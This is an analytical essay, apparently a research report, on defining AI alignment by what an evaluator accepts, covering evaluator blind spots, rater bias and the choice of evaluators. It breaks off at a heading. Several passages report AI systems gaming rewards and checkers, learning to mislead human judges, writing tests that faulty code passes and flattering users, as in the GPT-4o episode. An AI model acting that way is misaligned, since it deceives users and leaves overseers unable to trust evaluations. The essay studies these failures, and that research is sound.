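# Defining AI alignment by what an evaluator accepts: relativity to the evaluator and appeals to an idealized one

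## Defining alignment by what an evaluator accepts

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to around 2016, when researchers used it for a worry about future machines far more capable than people. Its use has since spread to the everyday work of making chatbots and software agents do what developers and users want, and it has picked up several meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment in its glossary as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

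An *output-based definition of alignment* counts a system as aligned if and only if its outputs are acceptable, whatever produced them. An output is anything the system produces or does, such as an answer, a piece of code or a bank transfer. Two systems that would give the same outputs in all the same situations are then equally aligned, even if one gives sound advice because its goal is to help and the other because sound advice happens to serve some unrelated goal. The two systems differ in a *non-behavioral fact*, which is a fact about a system's reasoning, goals or intentions that can't be determined from its outputs alone.

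The attraction is plain enough: people can inspect outputs, and they mostly can't inspect goals. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems that make decisions under uncertainty, defines alignment as a property of how a system selects actions and explicitly not as a property of the model's internals. But "acceptable" is an unfinished word, because somebody has to do the accepting. Putting that somebody in gives a schema:

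> System S is aligned for evaluator E if and only if E would accept S's outputs in the contexts that count.

The *reference evaluator* E is the person, group or procedure whose acceptance the definition refers to. E's *verdict function* V_E(o, c) gives "accept", "reject" or no verdict for output o in context c. A system S is aligned for E when V_E(o, c) = accept for every context c that counts and every output o that S would give there, and misaligned for E when at least one of those verdicts is "reject". If E rejects none of these outputs but has no verdict on some of them, S is neither aligned nor misaligned for E. E never sees most of what a widely used system produces, so the definition has to cover verdicts that E would give as well as those E has given.

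### The places left to fill

E is the least specified term in the schema. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". This description leaves open whose intentions count. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this relativity as essential to alignment, since nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics that describes what goes wrong when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. On this account, an AI system can perform almost perfectly and transparently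 and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of another.

The definition must also specify what E is shown. E might see only the output, the output and the reasoning that led to it, or the output and everything that happened afterwards. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, in the year 2000. Judges with the knowledge of 2000 might well accept that output, but judges who had watched transformers contribute to severe social harm years later might reject the same output. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, much as courts in negligence cases judge an act by what was knowable at the time.

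The schema must also specify how long E considers an output, because a doctor with ten seconds per page counts as a different evaluator from the same doctor with a free afternoon. The standard for acceptance can vary too. "Accept" might mean that the output does no harm or that nobody could have done better, and many outputs meet the first standard but not the second. "The contexts that count" could mean the situations in a test suite or everything the system encounters after public release, and either reading could allow occasional failures or none.

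### Where the schema occurs

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) gives an early formal version. It defines an "alignment verifier" as a function R_a that takes a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. R_a is thus applied to outcomes rather than to the system's actions. A probability distribution over such sequences is δ-aligned with respect to R_a when a sequence drawn from it gets a 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. So δ is the allowed probability of failure, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues read the informal literature of their day as setting it to zero. Alignment is always "with respect to" a verifier, just as in the schema it is always "for E". However, the definition has no third value, so R_a must return 1 or 0 even for sequences that nobody could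 understand.

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a looser version, in which an agent is "impact aligned" with humans if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. This seems to replace the schema's "would accept" with "would not reject". The two agree for most outputs but differ when people have no verdict. If nobody can judge an action, the agent can still count as aligned under Hubinger's definition, because nobody would judge the action bad, but not under the schema, which requires that people would accept it.

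Jha and colleagues give the most recent statement of this definition. They treat "aligned" as a relation, so that one must always say what is being aligned and to what, and they sort the machine-learning literature into three ideals. The output-based ideal, which they call Task Reliability, is that "An AI is 'aligned' if it does that which we want it to do." They include under it the common usage on which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers desire. But their wording sets a severe standard, because it counts a system as misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the *maximally competent* ones in at least one respect. Nearly every system ever built would be misaligned by this standard, and most acceptable outputs would fail to meet it.

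Their second ideal, Social Judiciousness, also concerns outputs but has a different evaluator. A recommender system that maximizes clicks exactly as its designers wished may succeed by their standards but fail by those of a society that becomes addicted or polarized as a result. Under Takeover Avoidance, by contrast, a system is misaligned if it *optimizes for* undesirable effects in the real world, and what a system optimizes for is a non-behavioral fact. So many researchers use the word "alignment" to mean something that isn't based on outputs.

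### Gabriel's list of targets

The definition leaves the standard of acceptance open, and there is a literature on what that standard could be. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, two kinds of preferences, interests and values. In the right-hand column, this report works out how acceptance relates to each.

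| Target | An aligned system does | The role of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person instructs it to do | E compares the output with the words of the request |
| Expressed intentions | what the person intends it to do | E recognizes the output as what E meant |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer | accepting an output is a piece of such behaviour |
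| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | an improved version of E does the accepting |
| Interests or well-being | what is best for the person, objectively speaking | none is needed, and E can be wrong |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society | depends on whose definition it is |

Gabriel uses King Midas, who gets exactly what he asked for when everything he touches turns to gold, as a warning about instructions. An evaluator who checked outputs against the wording of the request would have to accept that result. Further down the table, what the person says counts for less, and at "interests" it doesn't count at all, because a treatment can be best for a patient who refuses it. A definition by acceptance therefore fits intentions and preferences best. It is compatible with the last row only on some readings, although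 Gabriel describes maximally aligned AI as AI that did what it ought to do, "judged from an appropriate evaluative standpoint", and a standpoint is at least similar to an evaluator.

### Evidence and definition

People confuse the claim that E's acceptance is *evidence* that a system is aligned with the claim that alignment *consists in* E's acceptance. A jury's guilty verdict is evidence that the defendant committed the crime, and it also makes the defendant a convict. The jury can be wrong about whether the defendant committed the crime, but it can't be wrong in the same way about whether the defendant is a convict.

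Most testing of AI systems rests on the evidential claim. Santos-Grueiro (2026) observes in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that evaluators take compliance on a finite set of tests as evidence of a latent property that is supposed to govern behaviour elsewhere too. Bad results are also treated as evidence. Großmann notes that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, which makes sense only if alignment is distinct from outcomes.

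Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a human looks at log(1/ν)/δ randomly sampled sequences and judges all of them aligned, then with probability at least 1 − ν the system's behaviour is δ-aligned. For a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, that is only about 300 sequences. But the step from the human's judgement to actual alignment depends on what they call the Human Validator Assumption, which says that a human who observes a sequence can tell whether it is aligned. They admit that this can fail. Their example is a chatbot trained to make people happy, which learns that people become happier as their intelligence declines and steers conversations to bring that decline about. A human who reviews the conversations approves them because the users seem contented.

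On their view, the human has made a mistake, and R_a returns 0 whatever the human thinks, because R_a tracks human interests. The human's judgment is a way of measuring R_a, and it is sometimes wrong. If we instead define R_a as the human's verdict, the assumption becomes true by definition, the 300 samples always suffice, and the chatbot is aligned. This is the output-based definition relative to this evaluator, and under it we can no longer say that the human made a mistake.

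Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if things have it because certain judges would respond to them in a certain way. Being fashionable is plausibly response-dependent, unlike being poisonous. The definitional claim makes alignment response-dependent. E can still make some mistakes, since a tired or hurried E may reject something that E would accept under the conditions the definition specifies. But on this definition, a system cannot be misaligned for E if E accepts everything under those conditions.

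### A treatment plan with three readers

Suppose an AI system drafts a treatment plan for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The plan adds fluconazole, an antifungal drug, without changing the warfarin dose. Fluconazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, so the patient may bleed. The patient and the family doctor each read the plan and accept it. A pharmacologist notices the interaction and rejects it.

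If all three accept everything else the system produces, then the system is aligned for the patient and the doctor but misaligned for the pharmacologist, because only the pharmacologist rejects this output. The verdict is *evaluator-relative*: it can change when the reference evaluator changes and the output stays the same. The risk of bleeding is the same whoever evaluates the output. The verdicts don't contradict each other as long as each specifies its evaluator. A problem arises when a hospital wants to know whether the system is aligned, rather than aligned for a particular evaluator.

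The doctor's lapse is a common one. Abougalambou and Alenezi (2023), in *Knowledge and information sources of potential drug–drug interactions of healthcare professionals*, asked 135 doctors, pharmacists and nurses at three hospitals in Buraydah, Saudi Arabia, to classify 15 pairs of drugs, and on average they got 5 right. Pharmacists did better than nurses. In an earlier Saudi survey that they review, 47.8% of health professionals recognized the interaction between warfarin and fluconazole. Experts miss interactions too. In another study they cite, pharmacists caught 66% of the interactions when a patient's list had two drugs on it and 17% when it had sixteen. The pharmacologist may well miss a second interaction in the plan, in which case none of the three would reject the plan because of it.

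Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) collected real verdicts of this kind in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*. Four language models wrote medication lists for seven intensive-care cases, and seven critical-care pharmacists marked every drug "continue" or "discontinue" without knowing which model had chosen it. The models date from 2023, so their scores are no guide to current systems, but the pharmacists' reasons for rejecting drugs are still instructive. In reviewing GPT-4's lists, the median pharmacist gave "overt error" as the reason once and "therapy optimization" 19 times. The second label covers choices that are suboptimal but not necessarily harmful, such as a blood-pressure drug that the patient must take twice a day when a once-daily one would do. If the standard were "no overt error" instead of "best", most of those rejections would become acceptances.

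The pharmacists also disagreed about the most serious question, whether a recommendation was potentially life-threatening. At least one of the seven saw such a recommendation in three of GPT-4's seven lists. If all seven had agreed about those three lists, there would have been 21 such reports, but there were only 8. The pharmacists had the same specialist certification and read the same pages, so "ask a pharmacist" doesn't specify E either.

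### Difficulties and proposed repairs

E's ignorance and mistakes become part of what "aligned" means for E. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the formal principle behind this, that a judge who cannot tell two cases apart must give both the same verdict. The usual fix is to replace the actual evaluator with an *idealized evaluator*, a hypothetical one with specified improvements, such as more information, more reflection or less bias.

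Moral philosophy offers several idealized evaluators. An *ideal observer* is a hypothetical informed and impartial judge whose reactions are said to determine what is right. On a *full-information account*, what is good for a person is what that person would want, or want for themselves, if fully informed. An *ideal adviser* is this fully informed version of the person, asked what the actual person should want or do. There may be several equally defensible ways of improving the same evaluator, called *admissible idealizations*, and the resulting evaluators might not agree.

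People also dispute who E should be. Possible solutions are to choose E by a fair procedure or to use the law's "reasonable person". E may also change, possibly because of the AI system itself. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system alters the preferences and values that people later judge it by. One can respond by fixing E at a particular date or by asking what E would accept on reflection.

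Sometimes E cannot reach a verdict because the output is too long or too difficult for anyone to assess. The statement "this output is aligned" may then be neither true nor false, which is called a *truth-value gap*. The proposed solution is an *AI-assisted evaluator*, a human judge helped by AI systems that break up, argue about or check the output. This is part of research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a more capable AI system.

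An evaluator with that much help or information may also learn why the system wrote its plan. If E then rejects a good plan because of the system's reasons for writing it, the definition no longer depends only on outputs.

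## How an evaluator's ignorance and bias enter the definition

An output-based definition can draw no finer distinctions than the evaluator it refers to. The argument for this takes three steps:

1. Evaluators give the same verdict to two outputs that they cannot tell apart.
2. Some outputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart differ in ways that matter, for instance because one of them would injure somebody.
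3. So a definition by acceptance must treat the two outputs alike, and either both are acceptable or neither is.

The family doctor who overlooked the interaction between warfarin and fluconazole is one example, but the argument doesn't depend on carelessness. A conscientious doctor who has never heard of the interaction will approve the dangerous plan and a harmless one with equal confidence. Hardly anyone would dispute that an evaluator can give a dangerous plan and a harmless one the same verdict, but Mahran derives a good deal from this seemingly trivial claim.

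### Judges and their cells

Mahran describes judges by what they fail to distinguish. Σ is the set of everything a judge A might be shown, such as an output together with its context. A perception map P_A takes each item s to what A perceives. Two items s and s′ are equivalent for A when P_A(s) = P_A(s′). This relation divides Σ into *cells* of items that look the same to A, and the cells together form A's *partition*. A computes a verdict from what A perceives, so the verdict on s is g(P_A(s)) for some function g. Items in the same cell have the same value of P_A, so they must receive the same verdict. This holds whether A is a doctor, a committee or a language model.

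Mahran's worked example uses solutions to a maths problem. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution that the judge can't tell apart. A longer marking scheme doesn't help if it still covers only the final answer. Adding a judge who reads only the reasoning does help, because the two judges together can distinguish all twenty solutions. In general, a new judge improves the panel's ability to distinguish solutions if and only if that judge can separate some pair that all the existing judges confuse, so adding a judge with the same blind spots makes no difference.

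The main theorems concern what a judge can learn by testing a system. A system that separates every pair of items the judge separates can work out which of the judge's cells an item belongs to and reply accordingly. It can therefore pass any test the judge can grade, provided that each item has some acceptable reply. If the system confuses two items that the judge separates, it has to reply to both in the same way, so a judge who tries both will see it fail if no reply suits both. The most demanding test of this kind is the "echo test", in which the judge sends an item and accepts any reply that looks identical to it. Passing the echo test on every item shows that the system discriminates at least as finely as the judge, but puts no upper limit on how finely it discriminates. In the maths example, a system that reads the reasoning can behave exactly like one that ignores it, and the judge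 who reads only final answers can't tell which one is replying.

An acceptance is limited in the same way. We learn from it that the output lies in a cell whose members the judge accepts, but not which member it is. Judges also can't find their own blind spots by inspecting outputs one at a time, because they will report the same thing about both members of a pair they confuse, though seeing the two side by side may reveal the difference. The doctor can know that there are interactions they have never heard of, but can't list them.

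Mahran's cells have sharp boundaries, but real perception is less consistent. A doctor may notice an interaction on Monday and miss it on Friday. Mahran leaves open how far the results extend to graded perception. The model also covers only the ability to tell things apart, so a judge with very small cells can still give bad verdicts.

### A hundred plans

Suppose an AI system writes 100 treatment plans and a family doctor accepts them all, but a specialist would reject 20 of them because of dangerous drug combinations. Suppose also that the doctor can't tell the dangerous plans from the safe ones, so all 100 lie in a single cell. However hard the doctor tries, the only options are to accept all the plans, including the 20 dangerous ones, or reject them all, including the 80 good ones. The doctor would also accept all 100 plans from a system that wrote no dangerous ones, or from a system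 whose plans were all dangerous in this way. If alignment is defined by what this doctor accepts, all three systems are equally aligned.

A second doctor knows that warfarin interacts with many drugs but not which ones. Thirty of the plans include warfarin, and 18 of those are dangerous. Of the other 70, 2 are dangerous. This doctor makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting the 30 and accepting the 70, which lets 2 dangerous plans through and rejects 12 safe ones. In general, if cell i contains b_i outputs that the specialist rejects and g_i that the specialist accepts, the doctor must disagree with the specialist at least Σ min(b_i, g_i) times. This minimum is 20 for the first doctor and 14 for the second. The specialist has cells too, and some of the 80 "good" plans may contain an interaction that nobody has discovered.

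Reading more plans wouldn't help the first doctor, who can't recognize the dangerous ones and could accept 300 plans in a row even if 60 were dangerous. The sampling theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes a human who can recognize a failure.

### Missing information and misweighed information

An ignorant judge lacks information that would separate two outputs, while a biased judge has the information but weighs it wrongly and so can still favour the worse output. In Mahran's notation, ignorance is a defect in P_A and bias is a defect in g. Supplying the missing fact can show which defect is present. A doctor who withdraws approval on hearing about the drug interaction was ignorant. A rater who knows that a flattering answer is false, and still marks it as the better answer to a factual question, is biased.

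Ignorance and bias can lead an evaluator to the same verdict. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider why raters would reward an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. A rater may know the belief is false but prefer the more supportive answer, or may share the belief and think the answer is correct. They conjecture that the shared mistake matters most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as when chatbot users click a thumbs-up.

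Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured bias more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Across all five features, the models in the study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

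Those models are old by now, but the study also gives a clue to where such biases come from. It included four *reward models*, which are models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In a sample of their training data, people had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices correlated with the exaggerated features at +0.36 on average, while people's choices correlated with them at −0.12. So a modest lean in the training data seems to have become a strong preference. (Flattery was an exception, since the reward models liked it about as much as people did.)

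Correcting one such bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score well with a reward model and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the tester knows how good each answer really is. The tester has to look at what the retrained system writes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a replacement.

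### Random errors and exploitable ones

Occasional slips do little damage to the definition if "E would accept" refers to E's typical verdict, because they cancel out. If seven pharmacologists each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous plan, a majority will accept it only about 3% of the time. But if none of them ever learned about the interaction, the majority will be wrong every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about paid raters. Independent fluctuations average out, but a persistent shift in one direction, perhaps caused by stressful working conditions, remains however many ratings are averaged. The paper offers the stress effect as a hypothesis to test. There is better evidence that judges share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers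 used in training, reports a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent votes.

Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if, once we know whether an answer is correct, the chance of error doesn't depend on the question or on anything else about the answer. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. A wrongful acceptance is *exploitable* if the system can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

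Random errors are surprisingly tolerable in training. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. Wrong answers then earn ρ⁺ on average and right ones earn 1 − ρ⁻, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J is positive, right answers still get more reward than wrong ones, and training still pushes in the right direction, only more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths test. It reached 75.85% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

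A model trained to satisfy a checker can learn to exploit the checker's errors. Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, rigged a checker to wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. In another case, an AI judge wrongly favored stock opening phrases, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". A checker's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a system trained to satisfy it. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

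Biased human raters can have the same effect. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system is trained to get high scores from the reward model while staying close to its original behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. At β = 2, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 65%.

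To find out how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest.

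The definition covers everything a system would produce, including outputs that were rare before training. If E has one large blind spot, a system can be aligned for E while producing only outputs that fall within that blind spot.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to observe this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after RLHF. The 35 experienced readers who judged the answers had three minutes per question, too little to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) carefully. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

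The models' accuracy barely changed, but the share of their outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the passages and 14.3 for the programs. Among wrong outputs, the share that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for passages with a reward model built for the task, from 46.7% to 70.2% for passages with a general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. After being rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, the programming model wrote faulty programs that also passed the tests the students devised.

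Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the passage. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the passage experiment with the general reward model, and they didn't rerun the human study. They accept the broader claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

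So the original experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but its flaw illustrates ignorance very well. The reward model was not given the passage, so a right answer and a wrong one with equally fluent arguments fell in the same cell. It could reward fluency but not truth. Giving it the passage put the two answers in different cells.

A clearer case from practice came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated evaluations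 generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. An earlier statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback. (Whether flattery also changes what users go on to approve of is a separate problem.)

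If the reference evaluator is the users in the trial, and they accepted what they saw, the update succeeded under the output-based definition, even though OpenAI called the release "the wrong call".

### "These are faults of measurement"

A defender of the definition can reply that these errors are no objection to it, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees low is no objection to the definition of temperature. On this view, hurried readers, flattered users and a checker that errs because of the word "python" are bad instruments, and the remedy is to get better ones.

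This is right for some of the evidence, since a slip on a bad Friday is an error by E's own standard. Perhaps many of the readers who had three minutes would have rejected the wrong answers if they'd had an afternoon. But the doctor who has never heard of the interaction will still accept the plan, even with an afternoon to review it.

The comparison with the thermometer works because temperature is something other than the reading. If "aligned" just means that E accepts, then E's settled acceptance isn't a reading of anything and can't be two degrees low. Whoever calls it an error is comparing it with something else, and all of the sources above do so:

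| Source | Whose verdicts | What makes them errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | people with three or ten minutes | answers agreed by readers without a time limit; about 34 tests per program |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | AI judges and reward models | the majority of three people |
| Gupta and Joshi | automatic checkers | the reward that the designer intended |
| Shapira and colleagues | human raters and reward models | the falsity of the user's belief |
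| OpenAI | users in the trial | OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave |

In the first row, people are unreliable judges of whether a standard is met, while in the second their judgment is the standard. The concept of acceptance alone doesn't determine which role they have.

In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a reward model can favour flattery because it has learned the raters' preferences *correctly*, so the problem lies in those preferences and not in the modelling. If those raters are E, the flattering system is aligned by definition. One can object only by holding that it is bad to endorse a false belief even when the raters like the endorsement. OpenAI takes a similar view when it writes that it is responsible for interpreting user feedback "correctly", since feedback needs interpreting only if it is evidence of something else. Großmann separates deciding what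 AI should be aligned with from finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The reply about measurement treats the doctor's mistake as a failure to find something out, which is possible only if the target was something like the patient's safety and not the doctor's approval.

The defender could instead accept the consequence and give only a separate verdict for each evaluator. This is consistent, but the defender then can't also say that the doctor is mistaken.

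Suppose a doctor approves a plan because it seems safe, then learns of a drug interaction that makes it unsafe. The doctor will admit to having been wrong about the plan, rather than report a change in which plans they accept. So the doctor already had a standard besides approval, which was safety. We could build that standard into the definition in two ways. We could define a plan as aligned if it is safe, which makes the doctor's approval only evidence of alignment. Or we could define it as aligned if the doctor *would* approve it knowing everything relevant, which still defines alignment by approval, but by the approval of a doctor who doesn't exist.

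## Choosing the evaluator: users, crowdworkers, experts or the public

Giving the doctor more knowledge doesn't explain why the evaluator should be a doctor. The evaluator could also be the patient who has to take the drugs, the pharmacologist who knows more about them, or the taxpayers who may be paying for them. Developers of AI systems have mostly chosen among the system's users, paid crowdworkers, experts and the general public.

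Each group has a different claim to authority. Users have agreed to use the system and have to live with its answers. Crowdworkers have whatever authority their employer delegates to them. Experts are competent, and members of the public have the standing of citizens in a democracy. These claims don't all give authority over the same questions. A pharmacologist's competence is a good reason to trust their estimate of how likely a bleed is, but not to let them decide how much risk of bleeding the patient should run to get rid of an infection.

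### Users

Only the user knows what a request was for. If someone asks for "a short summary", nobody else can say with much confidence whether 200 words was short enough.

But users also accept things they wouldn't defend on reflection, such as GPT-4o's flattery. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that a record of people's choices mixes their values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, so someone who scrolls compulsively appears to want to scroll. What people choose can also differ from what they say they want. PRISM is a 2024 dataset of feedback on language models from people of many cultures. According to Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, the preferences its participants showed in conversation differed from the ones they had stated in a survey beforehand. So even for a single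 user, "the user accepts" could refer to what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would defend on reflection.

Developers also hear from only some users. Rodemann and colleagues list several errors from survey research that don't shrink as the sample grows: the sample may come from the wrong population, people who refuse to answer may differ from those who answer, and some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. A thumbs-up button seems open to all three. It collects verdicts only from people who press it, so collecting more of them won't show what everyone else thinks.

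When users are the evaluators, the most serious omission is people who are affected by the system but never use it. A landlord may be delighted with an eviction letter that misleads the tenant about the law.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

Crowdworkers were the evaluators in the best-known early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings by about 40 contractors. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also had to write good replies to delicate requests and say for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. Of the 19 who later answered a voluntary survey, 22%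 were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

The contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues call labelers, saw each request but not who had sent it or where the answer would appear. At first they also had to judge whether outputs were "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

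The labelers took their priorities from written instructions. They put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same people therefore acted as two different reference evaluators, and an answer preferred under one set of instructions could rank lower under the other.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, but similar rates can arise in very different ways. If every labeler shares one preference but departs from it at random on one comparison in six, two labelers agree with probability (5/6)² + (1/6)², or about 72%. Two labelers picked at random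 from a large pool also agree about 72% of the time if nobody makes random errors but one labeler in six consistently wants the opposite of what the others want. Averaging removes random noise in the first case, but overrides a minority's preferences in the second.

The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the preference wasn't limited to the people who had trained the model. This is a fairly weak test, though, because both groups came from the same two vendors.

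Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects their own preferences as well as the labelers', since they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers who supplied the requests also influenced it, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. A customer's interests can also conflict with those of the people who use the customer's product, for instance if the customer wants them to spend as long as possible on its platform. Ouyang and colleagues claim to have shown only that the method can align a model to a specific group, not that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

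### Experts

Many recent evaluations use experts because crowdworkers can no longer judge the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared work by people and models without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. Two experts still agreed only 71% of the time, so expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. An automated grader trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about as often as the experts did, though the tasks are far too different for a proper comparison. The experts may have disagreed partly because they judged style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness.

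OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. These judgments cover 29,511 cases, most of which were judged by two physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

Little of the variation in verdicts came from some doctors being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Which doctor one asks may still matter, because that 81.8% includes the ways particular doctors react to particular cases. It also includes plain inconsistency, and the two can't be separated because no doctor judged the same case twice. Inconsistency could be a large part of the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas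 cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself. In this dataset, doctors disagree more when they have to guess at missing facts about the patient or the question, but they seem able to agree on how to answer when medical science has no settled view. Giving evaluators more information may therefore help more than finding better-qualified ones. The effect is modest, however, and explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

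Experts' competence also doesn't justify all the judgments these evaluations leave to them. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and a majority of the models classified about 70% as normative. The models agreed only moderately with each other, so this figure is rough. But if it is close to right, the physicians are often deciding what a good answer ought to be like, and patients might reasonably think that decision is partly theirs.

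### The public

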